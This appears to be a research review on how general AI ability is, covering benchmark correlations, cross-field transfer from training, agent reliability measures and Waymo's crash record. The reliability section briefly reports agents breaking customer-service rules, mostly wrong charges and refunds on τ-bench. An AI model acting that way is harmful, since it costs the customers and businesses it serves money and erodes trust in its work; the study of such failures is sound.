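The research group Epoch AI compared models' scores on benchmarks (sets of test problems) in mathematics, coding, reasoning and other areas. It calculated a rank correlation for each pair of benchmarks, which is 1 if both put the models in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 for benchmarks in different fields, so a model that scores higher than others in coding will usually score higher in mathematics too.

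A high rank correlation between two fields does not mean that the models are good at both. If three models score 90%, 80% and 70% in mathematics and 3%, 2% and 1% at household chores, the rank correlation is 1, but all three are bad at chores.

*Principal component analysis* finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variance between models. This sum is the first component. Each later component is another weighted sum, uncorrelated with the earlier ones, that captures as much of the remaining variance as possible. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captured about half the variance. Its largest weights were all positive and fairly similar, so it works as a measure of overall ability. Many models lacked scores on some benchmarks, and Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates based on similar models, which may have made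 the benchmarks look more correlated than they are.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found an even stronger general factor. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, the first component captured 90% of the variance, compared with 40–60% in typical tests of human intelligence. But all five benchmarks consist of self-contained questions or short programming problems with checkable answers, whereas Epoch AI also included tests of agents and video. Using only five benchmarks also raises the figure, since the first component would capture at least a fifth of the variance even if the benchmarks were unrelated.

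Newer models generally beat much older ones in every field, which could produce these correlations without any transfer. Krakauer allowed for this by comparing each score with the score expected for the model's release date, and the first component still captured 77% of the variance. Some models are therefore better in all fields than others of the same age.

Model size could explain part of that, because a larger model can learn more in every field. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) examined whether scores on 19 reasoning tasks measure the abilities they are supposed to. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns adjusted for the number of parameters. Kearns also argues that the dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared, is largely a stand-in for size. But when Kearns put the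 scores on a different mathematical scale, two factors of similar importance (41% and 37%) replaced it, even without an adjustment for size. General ability therefore looks more or less dominant depending partly on how researchers scale the scores.

Krakauer thinks that models are becoming more specialised. On a set of four benchmarks, the first component captured 92% of the variance among eight models released in the year to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024. The later group has only four models, too few to establish a trend. Krakauer also points out that once the general factor is removed, most of the remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24. But removing the factor would produce roughly this average anyway. If five benchmarks have equal weight in the general factor, each model's remaining scores must add up to zero, which makes the average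 correlation about −0.25.

Developers train their models on many fields at once. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs every task, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one.

The second component is slight evidence for the contingent world. Models that score highly on it do better at agent tasks, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, than their overall ability would predict. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and the benefits apparently did not carry over fully to mathematics.

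By May 2026, however, the gap in mathematics had almost closed, according to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of the mathematics score that their general ability predicted. Either general ability had carried over or Anthropic had trained them harder on mathematics, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

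An unusual test that no developer had prepared for would be more informative. The closest Epoch AI has come is EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether models improve over repeated attempts. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that the models struggled to learn from experience, a weakness that had not been apparent from high scores on other tests.

The choice of benchmarks can also make ability look more general than it is. People who build benchmarks prefer tasks that are easy to run and score, and these are also the easiest tasks to train models on. Benchmarks seldom cover fields in which models can barely attempt the work.

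A single scale of ability fails most clearly when it includes people as well as AI models, because most people solve abstract visual puzzles almost perfectly but score near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. A statistical model with four abilities (abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agent work and older question-answering tests) predicts missing scores much better than one with a single ability. But scores are available for only about 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and test. Repeated runs of the statistical model identify the same four abilities only after researchers add assumptions, such as that an expert is at least as good as a generalist at everything.

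### Time horizons outside software

Time horizons, unlike correlations, show how far ability in one field lags behind ability in another. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compared nine benchmarks and found 50% horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more for software, mathematics contests and science questions, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or web pages were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at similar rates, which put computer use about two years behind.

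Similar growth rates could come from a shared ability or from companies working on both fields at once. Reasoning can also carry over to computer use while the agent still fails at the task. In a sample of 550 failures on OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, more than 75% involved inaccurate mouse clicks, often when the agent had a good plan.

Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year. At that rate, a tenfold improvement, or one nine of reliability per mile, takes about five and a half years, compared with Karpathy's guess of 20 to 30 months. METR based its figure on the distances drivers reported travelling before they had to take over. Drivers may use the system mainly where they expect it to work well, so the data is a rough guide. Tesla's cars run a specialised driving system, so their slow progress is weak evidence of how well a general-purpose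 model would learn to drive.

METR calls the results for individual benchmarks noisy. For one set of mathematics problems, the researcher Thomas Kwa estimated how long people would take by timing himself on 28 questions. Where METR had only an overall score, it assumed that longer tasks become harder at the same rate as in its software tests. The comparison also leaves out most of the skills used in management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

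The gap in computer use has since changed, but METR does not appear to have published a new ratio. METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (latest listed update May 2026) refers readers to the 2025 comparison, and *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) repeated the old figure in November. By August 2026, the best agent had scored 90.2% on a later version of OSWorld and Claude Fable 5 had scored 86%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), while people had completed about 72% of the original tasks. Software horizons also now exceed 16 hours, above which METR's tests are unreliable, so nobody can calculate an up-to-date ratio from these results.

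AI agents still struggle with harder computer tasks. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* describes a newer benchmark of 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each. Even frontier models scored low. An agent has to pass every checkpoint in a task, and tasks have 27 checkpoints on average, so it can score low even if it passes most of them. An agent that passed each checkpoint 97% of the time, independently of the others, would finish only 44% of tasks with 27 checkpoints.

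For text-based office work, by contrast, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* that AI improves across many tasks at once instead of suddenly mastering one group of tasks after another. They had workers judge AI's output on tasks from many occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The standard was low, since an answer only had to be minimally sufficient without edits.

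In that study, success fell by only six or seven percentage points when tasks became ten times longer, MIT Sloan reports. On METR's software tasks, the usual relationship between length and difficulty would cut a 70% success rate to about 24% for the same increase in length. METR considers a time horizon meaningless when length has such a weak effect, so time horizons are a poor way to compare this kind of office work with software.

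### Training in one field and testing in another

Researchers can separate transfer from the effects of broad training by training a model further on a single field, usually with reinforcement learning, and testing it on others. These experiments test whether the new training carries over. Because the models had already been trained on text from many fields, the experiments don't test whether a model can work in a field it has never encountered.

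In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base only on mathematics, one by reinforcement learning and the other by imitation of a larger model's worked solutions. The table shows the copies' scores as percentages.

| Test | Before | After reinforcement learning | After imitating solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
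| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |

Both copies became good at competition mathematics, but only the one trained by reinforcement learning improved on every other test in the table. Training by imitation damaged abilities the model already had, as it did with Lv and colleagues' tool-using agents. The large gains in planning and conversation may be partly superficial, because the starting model had not been trained as an assistant and may have been capable of correct answers that it did not give in the expected form.

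Smaller models benefited less. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose by 3.1 points in mathematics and fell by 1.8 points on the other tests combined. It improved at programming, so the losses came from questions about subjects such as law, finance and medicine. Hu and colleagues conclude that gains carry over only between fields with similar patterns of reasoning. However, when they repeated the experiment with a different, 3-billion-parameter model, the average on the other tests rose by 1.4 points.

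In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared training on checkable and open-ended work. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each. One copy trained on mathematics problems, and a program checked its answers. Another trained on open-ended chat requests, and a *reward model*, an AI trained on human preferences, scored its responses.

| Test | Before | After mathematics | After chat |
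|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 71.6% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 58.5% | 82.9% | 82.3% |
| Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 61.2% |

The last row shows how often an AI judge preferred the model's answer to a competitor's. Training on mathematics helped with open-ended requests, but only about half as much as training on chat did. A similar model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, drawn from many subjects, did not close the gap and reached only 30.3%.

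Transfer in the other direction was almost complete, since training on chat improved mathematics and programming about as much as training on mathematics did. This suggests that much of the training drew out abilities the model already had. Better formatting cannot explain the gain in mathematics, because the model's reasoning errors on MATH500 fell from 26.6% of answers to about 20%. The result for open-ended work is less certain, because an AI judge may favor the same qualities as the AI that scored the training responses. Writing a chat reply that a judge prefers is also much easier than running a shop.

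Other experiments disagree about which fields help which. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on mathematics improved puzzle-solving but made models worse at coding, contrary to the results above. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that mathematics benefits from training in any of the fields tested, while improving at logic and puzzles requires training on them directly. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), however, finds that mathematics helped every other field but gained little or nothing from them. The results evidently depend on the starting model and the choice of problems as well as the field.

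*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) suggests that some of these differences may depend on how much of each field was in the models' original training text. Mathematics, code and science, which are common in that text, gained most from training in other fields, while logic, simulation and data tables, which are rarer, gained little. Harder problems also gained less than easy ones, even in mathematics and code. If this explanation is right, ability will carry over least to fields with the least original training data, which is also where rare events cause trouble.

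Models seem to carry over some ways of working from one field to another. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), training on games improved a model's algebra even though it remained poor at the games. *MARO* (2026) also reports that training on simulated social interaction improved mathematics. A way of working, such as Koopman's habit of slowing down when a scene looks wrong, could help in situations that no training data covers.

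Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, describe such habits in a much larger model, the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.7 Code. They trained it on 1,700 coding tasks. The reward was the share of checks it passed, but on tasks that changed existing software, the reward fell to zero if the model broke anything that already worked. Before training, the median failed attempt on one benchmark passed 86% of the required tests. After training, on tasks it newly solved, the model was better at meeting every requirement, testing its work against the request and protecting existing features.

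After training on coding tasks, the model improved on all six outside benchmarks, which also tested coding. One consisted of projects lasting many hours, longer than anything in the training, and the model completed 5 of 20, up from 1. The researchers work for Surge AI, which built the training tasks. They also cite their group's earlier work, in which training another model only on office tasks raised its score on a software benchmark from 20.5% to 26.3%. Ability did carry over between fields in that case, but the model still failed nearly three-quarters of the software tasks.

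### The mathematical proofs of 2026

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI newsletter, 2026). Claude's training data could not have contained a proof, because none existed. Hutter's lookup table, which fails on everything it hasn't seen, would never have found one. The proof is therefore strong evidence that AI can do more than repeat its examples.

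AI performance in mathematics is weaker evidence about how AI handles unfamiliar events in other fields. New theorems follow the same rules of logic as old ones, so they involve no concept shift, and the problem statement fully defines success. In the weather and tool-use experiments, models also did best when an event was new but worked in a familiar way.

An AI can also fail many times at mathematics with little harm. Suppose each attempt at a proof has a one in 1,000 chance of success. If a program can check the proofs, 5,000 independent attempts give a 99.3% chance of finding a correct one. An AI driving a car towards a flooded road gets only one attempt, so the same success rate would give it a 0.1% chance.

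Checking answers cannot replace the ability to find them, because nobody could run enough attempts if each were a random guess. In July 2026, the AI model Fable helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao observed in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample was very quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. The model must have narrowed the search in some intelligent way. People can also help narrow a search, as Alpöge did by guiding Claude's approach for much of the work on the Riemann hypothesis.

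The proofs do not show how much of this ability came from training on mathematics, or whether the same models have improved as much at open-ended work. Yin and colleagues' results give a reason to doubt that they have, since training on checkable problems improved performance on open-ended requests much less than training on those requests did.

Those results support a gap between checkable and open-ended work, but Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also claim that the gap is growing. Whether it is growing can depend on how they measure it. Suppose horizons are 100 minutes in one field and 2 minutes in another, and both double every four months. The difference grows from 98 minutes to 196 in the first four months, but the first field stays 50 times ahead, and the second still reaches each level about two years after the first. To show that the gap is growing in a way that matters for forecasts,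 researchers would need to show that this delay is getting longer.

In METR's 2025 data, Tesla's self-driving was falling further behind AI on software tasks. If software time horizons double every four months and Tesla's every 20 months, the ratio between them grows about fivefold each year. A computer can score many driving outcomes, so the lack of an automatic check cannot be the only thing that holds a field back.

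## Whether agents become more reliable as they become more capable

Researchers usually compare time horizons across fields using the length of tasks that an agent fails half the time. Few employers could hand over work to an agent that fails that often, so it matters whether reliability rises with the horizons. A Princeton study found that reliability has barely risen, while METR data suggests that it rises as fast as the horizons but some years behind them.

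### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. They tested the models on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where the agent can change bookings and issue refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because the rest contained errors.

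Each agent attempted every task five times. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, made tools fail 20% of the time, or changed data formats and tool names. They also asked each agent how confident it was in its work and had another AI model check the records for broken rules. From this they calculated twelve measures, each with a best possible score of 1. The ranges below come from the study's online scoreboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

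| Group | What it measures | Lowest agent | Highest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same result on repeated attempts | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Consistency | Same mix of actions | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Consistency | Same order of actions | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Consistency | Same use of time and money | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Robustness | Accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Robustness | Accuracy kept when formats change | 0.82 | 1.00 |
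| Robustness | Accuracy kept when instructions are reworded | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Predictability | Stated confidence matches the success rate | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Predictability | More confidence in successes than in failures (guessing scores 0.5) | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Predictability | Both of these combined (Brier score) | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Safety | Share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Safety | Mildness of the violations that occur | 0.39 | 0.88 |

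The first measure, outcome consistency, is about whether an agent gets the same result each time it attempts a task. If the agent succeeds on a share p of its attempts, its score for that task is (2p − 1)². With five attempts, it scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. Two agents with the same 60% accuracy can therefore differ in reliability. An agent that always solves the same 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 40 scores 1, while an agent that solves every task three times out of five scores 0.04.

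An agent that consistently fails can also score high for outcome consistency. The least accurate agent in the study scored 0.80, though it got only 16.7% of tasks right.

The researchers corrected this measure after publishing a first version. The original formula scored any task with mixed results as zero, so it in effect measured the share of tasks on which all five attempts agreed. That share ranged from 30% to 75%, so even the most consistent agent in the first version had mixed results on a quarter of its tasks.

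### How much the scores improved

Overall reliability, the average of the consistency, robustness and predictability scores, ranged from 0.69 to 0.87. The least reliable agent had 16.7% accuracy and the most reliable had 74.6%. Reliability differed less than accuracy partly because it started closer to a perfect score. The most reliable agent closed 58% of the least reliable agent's gap to perfect reliability and 70% of its gap to perfect accuracy, so reliability lagged by less than the raw scores suggest.

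Reliability lags behind accuracy more clearly among the better agents. One with 66.5% accuracy had the same overall reliability, 0.84, as one with 79.1%. Over the two years of releases, reliability improved moderately on τ-bench but hardly at all on GAIA. Princeton reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that GAIA's open-ended tasks offer more ways to fail, but note that other differences between the benchmarks could explain the result.

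Some of the gains also follow from higher accuracy. An agent that claimed to be certain about every task would get a Brier score equal to its accuracy. The three most accurate agents (79% to 80%) had Brier scores of 0.80 or 0.81, so on this measure their stated confidence was hardly more useful than claiming certainty every time.

The agents have become better at estimating how often they succeed, but not much better at telling which attempts have failed. On τ-bench, most models' confidence did not distinguish the tasks they got right from the ones they got wrong, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. On GAIA, most models could tell the difference to some extent, but several of the newest were worse at it than their predecessors. This weakness matters most for unfamiliar events, because an agent has to recognise a failure before it can ask for help with it.

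Most agents handled broken tools well, but some did much worse when the researchers reworded a request. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can approach a task in more ways. These results come from two benchmarks, each run with one software set-up, and the tracker does not yet cover models released since mid-2026.

The researchers leave safety out of the overall score because including it can raise the score of an agent that breaks rules. One agent in the tracker broke a rule in about 6% of tasks, and the violations had an average severity of just over half the maximum. Its safety score was still 0.97, which would have raised its overall score from 0.86 to 0.89. The researchers would instead treat any fall in safety as a separate reason not to use an agent. Recent models break fewer rules, but they still make wrong charges and refunds, the most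 common violation on τ-bench.

### METR's success curve

METR approaches reliability through the length of tasks. It times skilled people on each task, runs an AI agent on it several times, and fits a curve to the agent's results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon for any success rate q is h × (1/q − 1)^(1/β), so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). When β is smaller, success falls more gradually and the 50% and 80% horizons are further apart.

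*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time was four to six times shorter than the length at which they succeed 50% of the time. Ord's simple model, which assumes one constant failure rate for every task, predicts a ratio of 3.1. METR's 2025 estimates for GPT-5, quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (2025), were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 5.5.

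The gap between five and three counts against the simple model, but several features of the measurement could have widened it. METR (2026) found that AI agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, which flattens the whole curve. When METR counted every attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 at tasks under 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. The ratio between the two horizons dropped from roughly ten to about four, even though only the scores on short tasks had changed.

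Errors in the human completion times have a similar effect. METR estimates that correcting them might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%. Together, those changes would reduce a ratio of five between the two horizons to about three, but both estimates are very uncertain.

The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises as task length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. In that range, a small change in an agent's success rate corresponds to a large change in task length, which can put the 80% horizon far below the 50% horizon.

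A mixture of easy and hard tasks can make a constant failure rate seem to fall, and it can also widen the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons, even with perfect measurements. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate within each task, with a half-life of 10 minutes on half of all tasks and 250 minutes on the other half. Its 50% horizon is then about 34.5 minutes and its 80% horizon about 6.9 minutes, a fifth as long. METR's ratio is therefore evidence against one failure rate for all tasks, but not against a constant rate within each task.

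### Are the failures random?

GPT-5's repeated attempts show that tasks do differ in this way. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had been an independent coin toss, six attempts at a task would all have had the same result only 3% of the time, not about two-thirds.

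Most of GPT-5's failures at this length were therefore specific to the task. If it succeeded half the time on the third of tasks with mixed results, chance accounts for about a third of the variation in its results, and differences between tasks account for the rest.

This limits what repeated attempts can achieve, even with a program that can recognise a correct answer. If each attempt were an independent coin toss, five attempts would solve 97% of the tasks. With GPT-5's pattern, they would solve about 66%, because it always fails a third of the tasks. To solve those, GPT-5 needs some ability or information that it lacks.

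When work repeats, a company can learn which tasks an agent fails on and plan around them, as it could with the agent that failed only on trips involving several airlines. A new kind of task has no such record, so the company has to rely on the agent to recognise its own limits. Rabanser and colleagues found the least progress in this ability.

### Why there is no 99% horizon

A 99% horizon would be more useful to an employer, but METR doesn't report one. Measuring it would require many more tasks, including very short ones that are hard to design and to time people on. An agent that fails 1% of tasks still has a 5% chance of passing 300 in a row, so even a perfect run on 300 tasks would be only fairly good evidence of 99% reliability. METR's whole suite has about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours. Repeating the same tasks helps little when failures depend on the task.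 Mistakes in the tasks would also matter more, because one broken task in a hundred would limit a perfect agent's score to 99%.

METR expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend to the others, because 50% horizons doubled every 207 days and 80% horizons every 204 days, a difference well within the margin of error. If the 80% horizon is always five times shorter than the 50% horizon, it reaches any given length 2.3 doublings later, or about 16 months at that rate. On the same curve, the 99% horizon is about 200 times shorter than the 50% horizon and reaches the same length four and a half years later. If horizons doubled every four months, that four-and-a-half-year delay would be two and a half years.

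That projection extends a curve from 80% to 99% with little data in between, and the failures on very easy tasks are a reason to doubt it. One alternative curve that METR tried caps success at 99.5%, a figure loosely inspired by research on how often people fail trivial tasks. It fitted about as well as the standard curve. If such a cap were real and did not rise in newer models, there would be no 99.9% horizon, because agents would not complete even the shortest tasks that reliably.

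Measurements at the long end of the scale are also uncertain, and were even before METR added its warning in May 2026 about those above 16 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon. Excluding the tasks that METR had made public, about 15% of the suite, would have lowered the estimate from 12 hours to just over 7.

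The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The check could not rule out that METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which would bias the trend.

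### Messier tasks and human judges

METR's tasks are tidier than most work. To see how much this matters, METR rated its longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether a mistake is irreversible, whether the surroundings change, and whether a resource can run out. Each additional kind lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points compared with what the task's length predicted.

However, the trend was the same for messier and tidier tasks. On tasks under an hour, success rates in both groups rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025. This is good evidence that agents reach a given success rate later on moderately messy tasks but improve just as fast. But the average task had only 3.2 of the 16 kinds of messiness, and none had more than 8, whereas the researchers thought that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15.

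Agents' measured performance also depends on how people score the work. A program can check that software passes its tests, but a person reviewing the whole result may still find it unusable. METR reports that agents score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole.

In a small experiment reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR staff gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 real problems from their own code and reviewed the solutions as they would a colleague's. One problem, adding simple comments to ten files, took a staff member less than five minutes, but none of the models completed it in about 30 attempts. An outside contractor needed an hour and a half, so much of the difficulty came from not knowing the project. These models are old, so the result is better evidence that context matters than of what agents can do now.

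METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results, like the reviewers' rejections of the research papers, don't show how fast the models are improving.

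### A lag or a delay

The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to, because Rabanser and colleagues try to remove the effect of accuracy from their scores, whereas METR's 80% horizon includes it. A model that improved at everything would have a longer 80% horizon even if its remaining failures were as hard to predict as before.

A company that keeps giving agents the same tasks should therefore see failures become rare, while one that assigns longer tasks as soon as agents can do them will see about as many failures as before. On METR's curve, the odds of failing a given task fall tenfold with every 3.9 doublings of the horizon. Those doublings take 27 months at the original pace, or 15 months if the horizon doubles every four months. Over that time, an agent's success rate on a task it now completes 80% of the time would rise to almost 98%.

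METR's comparison of curves gives the delay reading some further support. The version that best predicted results on unseen tasks used a single slope for all models, which means that horizons at every success rate grow at the same speed. If newer models had gained ability without reliability, their curves should have become flatter, but allowing for flatter curves did not improve the predictions.

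That support applies to well-specified software tasks that a program can score. On GAIA, where agents have to navigate the open web, Rabanser and colleagues saw accuracy rise with almost no gain in reliability, so the lag reading fits better there. Researchers could test the two readings more directly by running each new model hundreds of times on tasks that were already easy for its predecessors. The failure rate on those tasks should keep falling by the same factor with each doubling of the horizon if reliability is only delayed, but level off if it lags.

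## What the driverless-taxi record shows

Driverless taxis repeat the same task far more often than anyone can repeat a test of a software agent. Waymo runs the largest driverless-taxi service in the United States. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, which is enough to measure failures that happen once in tens of millions of miles. Waymo publishes its mileage and a list of its crashes, so outsiders can check its calculations.

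### Waymo and human drivers

Waymo calculates that its cars had about 3 crashes causing serious injury or death, compared with 58 for human drivers over the same distance in the same places, a reduction of 95%. The low count could partly reflect luck, but the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is about nine crashes, which would still be 85% fewer.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
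|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Injury, vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury, pedestrian involved | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury, one vehicle hitting the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Waymo's advantage is smallest in rear-end crashes, which make up almost half of its injury crashes. The figures include crashes regardless of fault, and a car has limited ability to avoid being hit from behind.

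To build the benchmark, Waymo's researchers start with the crashes police recorded in the counties where its cars operate, keeping only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. They then divide the number of crashed vehicles, rather than crashes, by the miles people drove. The average crash in US police records involves 1.8 vehicles, so counting crashes would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as an equally safe fleet that counts each of its own collisions.

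The next step adjusts for where in a city the cars drive. Suppose people have six injury crashes per million miles in the centre and two in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving in the centre, so they average three. If Waymo does three-quarters of its driving in the centre, the human benchmark it is compared with should be five.

The researchers also adjust for injury crashes that nobody reported to the police, which the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, estimates at 32% of the total. This raises the injury-crash benchmark by almost half. Without the adjustment, Waymo's injury-crash rate would be 74% below the benchmark instead of 82%. The serious-injury and airbag benchmarks have no such adjustment. Since companies must report even minor crashes of driverless cars, those two comparisons may understate Waymo's advantage.

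### Objections to the comparison

Waymo's cars are new, while the human average includes drunk drivers, teenagers and people in twenty-year-old cars without modern safety features. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman considers it unfair to compare Waymo with that average without adjusting for such differences.

Insurance data answers the part of this objection about the cars. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found that, over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The benchmark still includes drunk and distracted drivers, because nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive.

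The right human benchmark for robotaxis depends on the question. A city that wants to know whether robotaxis reduce injuries should compare them with the drivers it actually has. Judging whether AI drives as well as a competent person requires a stricter comparison, and the dispute about rare events is closer to this second question.

Other gaps in the comparison could favour either Waymo or human drivers. People crash more often late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for this because the mileage data is an annual average. None of its main cities has much snow. Some of its cars have nobody inside to hurt, although airbag crashes, which don't depend on passengers, fell by the same percentage as injury crashes. The results are also for cars with human backup, because a person can give *remote assistance* from a distance when the car's software has low confidence.

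### What Atlanta adds

Waymo first had enough data to include Atlanta in its results through March 2026. The table uses the figures through June.

| City | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
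| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |

Waymo's percentage reductions in injury crashes, relative to human drivers, depend heavily on how often people crash in each city. The reduction is larger in Atlanta than in Phoenix, even though Waymo had about 45% more injury crashes per mile in Atlanta. Waymo's own crash rate better shows how well its driving carries over from one city to another. That rate varies by a factor of 1.7 across the five cities, while the human rate varies by a factor of 3.4.

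Waymo's skill at ordinary driving therefore seems to hold up under a covariate shift from one American city to another. Carol Flannagan, a University of Michigan researcher quoted in Waymo (2026), thinks the consistent results across cities strengthen the conclusions. But Atlanta's rate comes from only about seven crashes, so the true rate could plausibly be half or twice as high. The lack of serious-injury crashes there is even weaker evidence, because human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance.

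Waymo also prepares its cars for a new city. It sent test vehicles to Tokyo to learn local traffic patterns before offering rides there, Wessling reports in The Robot Report. The Atlanta results are evidence that a prepared system can adapt to a similar city, but much weaker evidence about how it would handle a city with snow or events too rare to appear in 8.6 million miles.

### How many miles it takes to measure deaths

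Deaths are so rare that even Waymo's mileage barely reaches the distance needed to assess them. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock worked out that distance in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the RAND Corporation. They used the US average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet with that death rate would drive N miles without a death with probability

e^(−1.09 × N / 100,000,000).

If a driverless fleet had the same death rate per mile as human drivers on average, its chance of covering about 275 million miles without a death would be 5%. A fleet that covers that distance without a death therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that it is no deadlier than the average human driver.

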